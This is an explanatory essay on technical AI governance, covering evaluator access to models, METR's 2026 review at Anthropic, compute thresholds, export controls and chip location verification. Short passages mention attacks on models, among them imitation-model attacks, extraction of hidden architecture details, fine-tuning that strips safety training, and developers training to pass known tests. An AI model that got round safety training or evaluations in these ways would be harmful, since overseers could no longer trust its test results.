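# Technical AI governance as a research field and a career for engineers

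## What technical AI governance is and what it covers

Technical AI governance is the use of engineering, computer science and mathematics to help institutions make, carry out and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. People in the field work on questions such as how a regulator can find out what an AI model is able to do, or how a company can protect a model from theft.

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called model weights, that determine how the model responds to any input. Training is the long calculation that sets the weights. Inference, or running the finished model, is a separate and far smaller calculation that happens every time somebody uses it. Both require computing power, or compute, which for large models comes from specialised chips that data centres hold by the thousand. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic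 step such as a multiplication. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP. Frontier models are the most capable of their time, or close to it.

AI governance is the set of processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. Lawyers, economists and political scientists do most of the work in this field. The technical part exists because many rules depend on measurements or mechanisms that nobody has built yet.

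### The definition and the map of the field

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024; journal version April 2025) gives the usual definition of the field, "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". "Technical" here covers the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields. The survey has 33 authors from universities, policy institutes and a few companies. The label was new enough that when they searched two scholarly databases for papers on "technical" AI governance or regulation, no title or abstract matched. They instead drew on the general governance literature and on sessions with more than thirty researchers and practitioners.

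On their account, such work helps in three ways. It can identify where somebody needs to act. For example, an engineer who follows progress in video generation can warn of deepfakes before they become common. It can also inform a choice between policies, since whether a registration duty works better than a disclosure duty may depend on technical details that legislators don't know. Finally, it can improve the policy options by supplying the means to enforce or comply with them. Better methods for testing a model from the outside, for instance, would make third-party audits more useful and strengthen the case for requiring them.

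The survey sorts the field by capacities, which are the things a governing body needs to be able to do, and by targets, which are the parts of AI it acts on. The targets are data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment, which means the use of a system in the real world.

Assessment means evaluating what systems can do and what effects they have. Access lets outsiders interact with a system, including its internals, and obtain relevant data without harming privacy unacceptably. Verification means checking a claim. It is similar to assessment, but finding out what data went into a model is assessment, while confirming or refuting a developer's claim to have trained it on a particular dataset is verification. Security keeps unauthorised people from using, copying or tampering with a system or its data. These four capacities apply to each of the four targets, which gives sixteen combinations.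 The table below shows one problem from each.

| | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessment** | Finding harmful or unlicensed samples in training data | Telling AI workloads from other computing | Testing capabilities reliably | Measuring effects on society |
| **Access** | Letting auditors query a dataset while protecting the people in it | Sharing public computing resources fairly | Letting outsiders examine a model | Letting researchers study user logs |
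| **Verification** | Proving which data trained a model | Checking where a chip is | Proving who did the training | Recognising AI-generated content |
| **Security** | Stopping users from extracting training data | Making chips hard to tamper with | Preventing theft of weights | Detecting attacks on a running system |

Two other capacities apply to all four targets, so they have no cells of their own. Operationalization means translating principles and legal requirements into concrete procedures and standards. Ecosystem monitoring means tracking how AI, its industry and its effects are developing.

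One problem in assessment is how to interpret a test in which a model doesn't show a dangerous skill. The model may lack the skill, or the test may have failed to draw it out. The evaluator often can't tell which, because a small change in the wording of a prompt can change the result. Tests of behaviour therefore give only a lower bound on what a model could do. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out evaluations, so the law relies on tests with this weakness.

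One access problem is that studying how chatbots affect their users requires records of real conversations, which are private. When it was published, the survey identified no model provider that had made such records widely available, even in a form that protected users. It suggests a model from medicine, the British platform OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers analyze patients' records where they are already stored. The researchers can't see the raw data, and their activity is open to view.

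The verification example is watermarking, which puts a signal in a model's output that people cannot perceive but a detector program can. Policymakers in several countries favor the idea, and Article 50 of the EU's AI Act depends on AI-generated media being detectable. Reuel and colleagues judged that the tools of the time could not meet that requirement. Watermarks hold up better in images and audio than in text, because a program can change image and audio values slightly without anyone noticing, while text has less room for a hidden signal. Forgery is another concern, because two similar models might produce marks that a detector cannot tell apart. A creator can instead attach a signed record of origin to a file, but anyone can remove it. It is also unclear what a detector should report about a genuine photograph retouched with an AI tool.

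Fine-tuning, the further training that customers use to adapt a model, poses a serious security problem because a small amount of data is often enough to repurpose the model for malicious use. Researchers have proposed ways to make harmful fine-tuning difficult or ineffective while still allowing harmless fine-tuning, but at the time of the survey nobody had shown that these methods withstand a determined attacker.

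One operationalization problem arises when a regulator learns that a widely used model has a serious flaw. Possible corrections range from limits on particular users or features to a complete shutdown. A shutdown could break every hospital or bank service built on the model, so engineers need to work out how to withdraw it without breaking those services. In ecosystem monitoring, the two best-known databases of AI incidents log news articles, so they miss incidents the press didn't report. They also rarely record which model was involved or what safeguards it had, which an analyst would need to know to work out the cause.

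To help readers find problems they could work on, the survey includes a guide that matches problem areas to seven backgrounds. Hardware engineers get areas such as chip specifications, chip location, tamper-resistant enclosures and the protection of weights. Cryptographers get all five areas under access and six of the eight under verification, which makes sense because so many of those problems require proving one fact while keeping the rest secret. For mathematicians and statisticians, the guide suggests impact studies, forecasting and environmental accounting. The guide is rough, and it lists three areas under no background: evaluating AI agents, tracking models that change after release, and mapping the supply chain. The last omission looks like an oversight, because the survey elsewhere recommends such mapping to help against chip smuggling.

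The paper acknowledges that much of this is speculative and does not claim that solutions are feasible. Some would also be dangerous if misused. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in a chip that report on or limit its use, could reveal what the largest developers are doing in private, but could also let a government watch individuals who use the same chips for legitimate purposes.

### Where the boundary runs

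Few people would dispute that a watermark detector belongs to the field. It lets a regulator or a newspaper check a claim about where a picture came from, without changing the model's behaviour.

A forecast of data-centre power demand is a less obvious case, because it involves no machine learning or work on AI models. It still belongs under ecosystem monitoring, since the definition covers analysis as well as tools, and Reuel and colleagues list both prediction and environmental impact among their problem areas. But the classification depends on how the forecast is used. If a utility used it to decide how many turbines to order, it would be ordinary energy planning.

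It is hard to decide whether methods that make models safer belong to technical AI governance. Reuel and colleagues exclude work that directly improves the performance, safety or robustness of AI systems, even though they consider it highly relevant to governance. They are interested in technical work as a tool for enacting governance, while safety research aims to improve the system itself. The distinction makes some sense, because a training technique that makes a model better behaved does not, on its own, give anyone outside the company a way to know whether the company used it, or to insist that it should.

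The line between technical AI governance and AI safety is thin in practice. The survey excludes work on making a model harder to trick, which it counts as safety research, but includes work on detecting such attacks while the model is running, because a provider can then block the output and report how often they occur. It also includes resistance to malicious fine-tuning, even though that is clearly a property of the model, because it would give policymakers more choices about releasing weights to the public. The survey acknowledges that security is where the field comes closest to AI safety. The boundary depends more on purpose than on technique, so an engineer's work on a single method could count as either. This is a reasonable way to limit a survey, but an engineer probably shouldn't turn down a project because of it.

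### Access against security

Some of the capacities conflict, and Reuel and colleagues single out access and security. Their survey gives the example of LAION-5B, a large public image dataset that consists of web addresses and descriptions, not the images themselves. If its maintainers deleted addresses that led to harmful images, anyone could find exactly those images by comparing the old version with the new one. The open change log that lets outsiders check the maintainers' work also exposes the deletions. A method for deleting entries silently would avoid this, but it would let less scrupulous developers hide what they had done.

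With models, the trade-off depends on how deep the access goes. Black-box access lets an outsider send inputs and read outputs, as any customer can. It can reveal that a model gives dangerous instructions or treats groups of people differently, but it shows little about why. For the reason given above, it also cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, argued with others in 2024 that black-box evaluations can mislead and offer limited help in fixing the failures they find.

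White-box access, at the other extreme, lets an outsider inspect the model's weights and intermediate calculations, and retrain it to see what it will do under pressure. A researcher can then look for the mechanism behind a behaviour, or test whether a refusal is robust or superficial. Methods that read a model's internals were still largely untested in practice when the survey came out, so the advantage was partly potential. Grey-box arrangements fall between these extremes, such as showing the probabilities behind each word or offering fine-tuning through the developer's own service.

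Each increase in access to a model also helps attackers. With only black-box access, an attacker can train an imitation of a model and use it to design attacks that work on the original. Researchers have used the raw scores behind a language model's word choices to work out the width of its internal layers, which its owner considered secret, although it is unclear how much of a practical threat this is. Fine-tuning services can let customers remove a model's safety training. Nobody has yet studied the full range of access well enough to tell a regulator how much insight each level provides and how much risk it carries.

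Structured access tries to give outsiders some of the insight without the risk, by letting them study the model under controls without ever holding the weights. In one version, a researcher proposes a query, the owner approves it and runs the computation, and the researcher receives only the approved result. The researcher can learn the answer to a specific question about the model or its training data, but nothing else. A stronger version uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that runs a program without exposing its contents even to the machine's operator. An evaluator could load tests and the developer could load weights, and neither would see the other's material. Reuel and colleagues say such a system should be easy for the developer to set up, leak nothing about the model to the auditor or about the audit to the developer, and create no new security vulnerabilities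 for the developer. The audit has to stay secret because a developer who knows the test can train for it. Few working applications existed when they wrote. Purely mathematical alternatives, which keep the model encrypted throughout the calculation, made the calculation about a hundred times slower.

Developers have good reason to be cautious about access, because stolen weights defeat most other controls. Usage limits, identity checks, output filters, misuse monitoring and the power to withdraw a model all operate on the developer's servers, so anyone who copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere avoids them. The copy keeps its safety training, but fine-tuning can remove it. The thief still needs chips to run the model, which is one reason for the interest in compute as a separate means of control.

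*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer's defences should be able to stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 covers opportunistic professional hackers, and level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 covers those agencies' top-priority operations. With this scale, a regulator can ask for a particular level instead of "adequate" security. Outside researchers with deep access count as possible insiders.

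### METR at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave outside evaluators much more than black-box access. Staff from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The effort was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the staff's own use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the arrangement as employee-like access. It explains that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of the information would help malicious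 actors or competitors, so it shows the information to evaluators and lets them publish conclusions.

METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for governance because a company whose models help build their successors may move faster than anyone overseeing it. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was a composite of benchmark scores, which METR estimated had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions about how hard the benchmark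 tasks are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration and called the guess substantially uncertain.

A customer with black-box access could not have produced even these loose numbers, because they depended on scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports. The public report, from August, put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. By Brinsa's account, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure could plausibly be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models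 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which the public report alone gave readers little reason to suspect.

The public could not check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold what "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent editing, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement to a degree that METR considered less than ideal.

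Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face and a co-author of the 2024 survey, thinks the expertise of evaluators and the repeatability of their tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Other researchers cannot repeat an analysis if its data has been redacted.

The security worry is real, even if companies can also use it as an excuse. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March, and in May had probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint staff had accidentally left exposed. METR believes no sensitive information got out, and it treated both incidents as near misses. An evaluator that holds a frontier developer's secrets becomes a target worth attacking, so its defences have to improve as its access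 grows.

The arrangement amounts to structured access enforced by people instead of sealed chips. METR could look at the company's information, but Anthropic controlled what was released and could decline individual requests. Better technology might improve on this slightly, for example by letting the public confirm that a published figure came from the company's data without seeing the data. It would not settle who decides which figures are trade secrets and which the public is entitled to know. Reuel and colleagues warn against expecting technical fixes to resolve such questions, which they regard as political, and they add that somebody will have to manage the balance between conflicting capacities. In 2026, Anthropic largely managed that balance for its own arrangement.

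## Computing power as a means of governing AI

METR could study Anthropic's records because Anthropic gave it access. A government that wants to know who is training large models, or to stop someone from training one, cannot rely on developers to cooperate. It can instead regulate the chips that every developer needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for this approach. Five of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and most of the others worked at universities and policy institutes. The authors disagreed about which of the policies described in the paper would be wise.

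### From chips to governance

The argument for governing AI through compute starts with how much compute matters. Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold increase. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two years or more, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips. They kept buying because a language model's error at predicting the next word falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase, a pattern researchers call scaling laws.

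Scaling laws are less useful for predicting particular skills, some of which have appeared abruptly. Small specialised models are another exception. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, about a hundredth of the compute used to train a model like GPT-4. Compute is therefore a good guide to which general-purpose models are the most capable, but not to whether a narrow model trained on biological data is dangerous.

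A government also has to be able to regulate compute, and Sastry and colleagues give several reasons why it can. Large data centres are hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips are also countable and have known speeds, so an inspector who knows how many a company has had, and for how long, can calculate the most computation it could have used for training.

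The last reason is that very few firms can make them. When the paper came out, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. China is trying to build its own supply chain, but *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimated in September that Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia.

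Outsiders can use satellite images to estimate how much computing equipment a data centre can hold. For *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia and measured the cooling equipment on the roofs. Chips turn their electricity into heat, so a building's cooling capacity indicates how much computing equipment it can hold. One of the campus's three zones had so little cooling that it probably held no powerful AI chips. The other two had four densely cooled buildings, with an estimated capacity of 286 megawatts. The researchers concluded that three of the four were running, based partly on vapour above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans.

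Converting megawatts to compute took more guesswork. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the mix from estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed a four-month lag before installation. They estimated the capacity as equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Even the top of the range would be only about an eighth. The estimate is good enough for comparing countries, but it can't show what the chips are computing, and a government might defeat the method by building underground.

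Sastry and colleagues argue that governments could use compute to improve visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. It could come from satellite images, reports by cloud companies, or an international register that tracks each AI chip from the factory to its owner. Allocation means influencing who gets compute. Governments already do this when they subsidise computing for universities or deny chips to rivals. A bolder version is a "compute reserve" that would buy up new chips and release them faster or slower, much as a central bank manages the money supply. Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations. A cloud company could cut off a customer who broke the rules, and some engineers hope to build limits into the chips themselves.

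In most industries the law concentrates on harmful uses of a product. The paper argues that AI needs more than this because a single copy of a model runs on little compute, so once the weights leak, no regulator can find all the copies. Training a frontier model is much easier to detect. This argument is persuasive for catastrophic misuse by criminals or hostile states, but much less so for something like biased hiring software, where the user is a company that courts can hold accountable.

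### Compute thresholds

The simplest way to write compute into law is a threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties. For a language model, a developer can estimate the amount before training starts:

C = 6ND

Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where C is measured in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. The factor is six because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

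That model would fall below the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

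The US federal government has moved away from such thresholds. It revoked the 2023 order and dropped a January 2025 rule that would have put export controls on the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

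*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute thresholds as a first filter. A regulator needs an easy way to decide which models deserve attention, preferably before release. A developer can calculate training compute in advance, and a cloud company can check it. Cheating is difficult because a developer who uses less compute generally gets a worse model, and the cost of large training runs keeps small firms out of scope. But Heim and Koessler don't treat compute as a measure of risk, since a large model may turn out to be harmless. They think that crossing a threshold should trigger notification and testing, and that the test results should largely determine which safeguards the model needs.

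Critics doubt that such a crude number can do even this. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* compares thresholds to the standard units that revolutionary France imposed in place of its many local measures, because in both cases the state simplifies a complicated reality in order to administer it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that thresholds are poorly suited to problems such as sexual deepfakes and racial bias, and defends them only as a way to choose which models to evaluate. Thresholds are crude, as the critics say, but a filter is supposed to be simple and should be judged by whether it picks out the right models.

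Deciding what the filter should count has become harder. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. A year later, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which Heim co-wrote for the European Commission's research service, recommended counting by default all computation that contributes directly to the finished model's weights. Developers had begun to make large gains in ways that the older definition missed, and the study notes that its advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

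Erben and colleagues also recommend setting the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, regardless of their capabilities. By mid-2025, more than 30 models had been trained with about 10^25 FLOP, according to an unofficial wiki, EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*. If that count is right, the EU's threshold already covered more models than they recommend.

### Cloud customers and the remote-access gap

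Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so a regulator may know where the chips are without knowing who is using them. Know-your-customer schemes, which take their name from banking, would require cloud companies to identify and report their largest customers.

The 2023 US order called for such a scheme for foreign customers. A cloud company would have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer rented enough compute, in a sufficiently large data centre, to train a model above 10^26 FLOP. The company could have spotted a very large training run without looking at the customer's data, because it knows how many chip-hours it has billed, which chips it has rented out and how it has connected them.

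Customer checks also matter for export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has prohibited sales of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations, with some later changes. A Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a third country, because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not count cloud computing as an export, as CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) explains. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled chips and penalise violations. The bill went to the Senate the next day, and the unofficial tracker Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* showed no further action as of June.

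That same week, BIS relaxed its policy on direct sales of some chips to China. It began to consider licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, on conditions that included customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

BIS then addressed renting in a rule that has been in force since 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It regulates the chips, not the cloud service. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau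 or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed, added up across linked data centres. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Running at 30% of their peak speed, they would need almost eleven months to train the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier, and about fourteen years to reach 10^26 FLOP. BIS is therefore trying to cover much smaller customers than the 2023 order would have. The limit depends on chip speed, so it applies whether the customer is training models or running them.

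The rule's weak point is probably the word "knows". Suppliers will have to ask data centres about their customers, and data centres will have to find out who owns those customers, in effect a know-your-customer duty. A Chinese developer could try to hide behind a company with no visible Chinese parent. The rule also doesn't stop anyone who already has smuggled chips.

### Efficiency and the DeepSeek dispute

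Every year developers find ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years. The factor of three is illustrative, but it is close to an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI. According to EA Crux Project, Epoch AI found that efficiency doubles every eight months, or increases 2.8-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for the doubling time. With that interval, the two-year figure would be between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Anywhere in that range, a law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would soon fail to cover models as capable as the ones that prompted it.

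Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown, whose work Sastry and colleagues draw on, distinguish two consequences. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given capability. The performance effect is that the actors with the most compute use the same discoveries to pull further ahead. Suppose the compute used in the leading developer's training runs also grows fourfold a year, which is about the historical rate. In two years the leader will train with 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, almost 150 times the 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP a follower will need to match the leader's old model.

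For some risks the performance effect matters more. If the concern is a model that can find software flaws no other model can find, a regulator can keep watching the few companies with the largest data centres. Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But a model that can help someone design a pathogen is just as dangerous when many other models can do the same, so controls on compute can only delay that risk. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the delay, and the most powerful chips, to develop defences before the capability spreads.

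In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled some of the best American ones. R1 was built on V3, and DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run had cost about $5.6 million in chip time, on Nvidia chips designed to comply with the 2022 export rule. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day that month. To many people, DeepSeek seemed to have refuted the case for governing AI through computing power. Commentators said that compute mattered less than everyone had thought and that export controls had failed.

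Heim replied in a commentary for RAND that compute still mattered. DeepSeek had acquired its chips before the United States tightened the controls in October 2023, so the tighter controls had yet to take full effect. Efficiency gains would also be worth more to companies with more chips, which could run more experiments and serve more users. DeepSeek's chief executive had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

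The arithmetic mostly supports Heim. V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a sixth of the 2 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4, released 21 months earlier. If efficiency had tripled every year, the expected share would have been about a seventh. V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was probably somewhat ahead of the trend, but it did not break from it. The result is a bigger problem for compute thresholds, because one of the most discussed models in the world was well under the EU's threshold.

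### From training to running models

R1 was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Such models give better answers when they use more compute at that stage, so two models with the same training compute can now differ considerably in what they can do. Erben and colleagues list this among the reasons the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened.

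Running a model, known as inference, takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. The 70-billion-parameter model would therefore have to process 45 trillion tokens, three times its training data, to use as much compute as its training did. Popular models process enormous amounts of text, and most AI compute went to inference even before reasoning models existed. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of 90% from Amazon's cloud business.

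This change makes thresholds based on training compute less useful, but it may make control over chips more valuable. A company or country with few chips can run fewer copies of a model, with less computing power for each copy's reasoning. This constrains a state that wants to automate its research or a large cyber campaign, but it won't stop a criminal who needs only one copy.

### Risks and guardrails

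Sastry and colleagues warn that governing compute could do serious harm. Reports on who is computing what could expose personal information and trade secrets, and a regulator that collected them from every leading developer would be an obvious target for spies. Controls could also hold back the economy, since digital businesses have grown partly because nobody needed permission to use a computer. Their broadest concern is the misuse of power. Officials could abuse their authority over who gets compute, large companies could lobby to turn that authority against competitors, and hackers could take over a remote off-switch.

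"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" proposes five guardrails. Governments should leave consumer devices and small-scale computing alone, which is feasible because only about 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip. They should use methods that protect privacy, ideally ones that show a regulator only whether a computation complied with the rules. They should reserve compute controls for harms that nobody could compensate for afterwards, and review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year. Finally, they should limit the regulator's power by law, for example by restricting what it can ask for, protecting whistleblowers and allowing its decisions to be challenged in court.

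The exemption for small-scale computing is the hardest of these to maintain. Sastry and colleagues say that renting enough compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost at least $100 million, though the prices and chip speeds they assume imply about $500 million. No university laboratory spends that much. But 760 H100s, the limit in the November 2026 rule, would rent for about $37 million a year at the same prices. That rule covers only customers with ties to embargoed countries, but regulators would face the same pressure to lower a general threshold as efficiency improves. A lower threshold will eventually cover universities and start-ups. If regulators don't lower it, however, models with dangerous capabilities will fall below it, and Sastry and colleagues accept that governments will then have to rely more on other tools.

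## Verifying what developers and states do with AI

A rule about chips or training runs works only if somebody can check whether people follow it. Verification means giving a party that does not trust a developer good reason to believe a specific claim, such as how much compute a training run used. It differs from assessment, which examines what a model can do.

Regulators mostly rely on what developers tell them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that none of the EU, the United States and Britain has set up an independent technical means of checking the compute figures that developers report.

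Three kinds of claims are worth checking. An exporter may claim that its chips are where it sent them. A developer may claim that it ran certain computations on its chips and no others. A state may claim that it has no chips beyond those it has declared. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others, since a chip can be where the exporter sent it and still be used to train a prohibited model.

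### Where the chips are

Location is the easiest of these to check. The leading method, ping-based location verification, times a chip's reply to a signal:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature matches the key registered for that chip.
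4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The chip can therefore be no farther from the server than light travels in half the round-trip time. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 km away. The true distance is usually well under the limit, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, cables take indirect routes and the chip needs time to compute its answer.

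Delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. A chip in Malaysia on a bad connection might take 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, which is also consistent with the chip being in most of China. A slow reply is therefore inconclusive, and the regulator has to try a closer server or send somebody to look. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, provided that it came from the right chip. The key is needed to confirm this, because without it a fast reply would show only that something nearby had answered.

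The method therefore depends on keeping the key secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that an adversary with physical access to a chip might extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead, and re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judged timing checks much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls. It also judged that chipmakers could add them through software alone, and estimated that setting up and running such a system for several years would cost under $1 million. A million dollars would buy only about 27 chips at the prices in a deal cited by AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, in which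 more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most thorough comparison of methods. It assesses whether physical inspections, inspections by mail and by video, inventory software and geolocation are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings passed, and all the other methods fell short on security. Feldgoise explained the findings to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

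The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions about costs and smuggling. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. CSET recommends a ping system backed by a small number of physical inspections. This makes sense because a suspicious ping is only a lead that someone has to follow up.

The benefit is harder to estimate than the cost. Location checks would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on getting around them, but Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling they would deter unknowable. Nobody is sure how much smuggling takes place, either. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed over ten schemes, which sets a minimum, but researchers have to guess how much smuggling remains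 hidden. The total is twice what investigators have found if half is hidden, and ten times as much if 90% is.

Nvidia has called the diversion "a drop in the bucket" beside the compute China already has. But if the smuggled chips were about as fast as H100s, 450,000 of them would have more than five times the estimated capacity of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* opens with a 2025 remark by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, however, Huang acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

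### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would legally require checks of this kind. In early December 2026 it was close to passing. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it, along with two other chip bills, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Bloomberg reported that the final text could come out within days.

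The bill has become looser since its introduction. The original text, the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. By July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed several acceptable mechanisms, including periodic audits, certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, and pings. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the department a year and lets it choose the mechanism. Faisal describes the December version as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring. Allowing either one could matter a good deal, because the CSET team found inventory software insufficiently secure.

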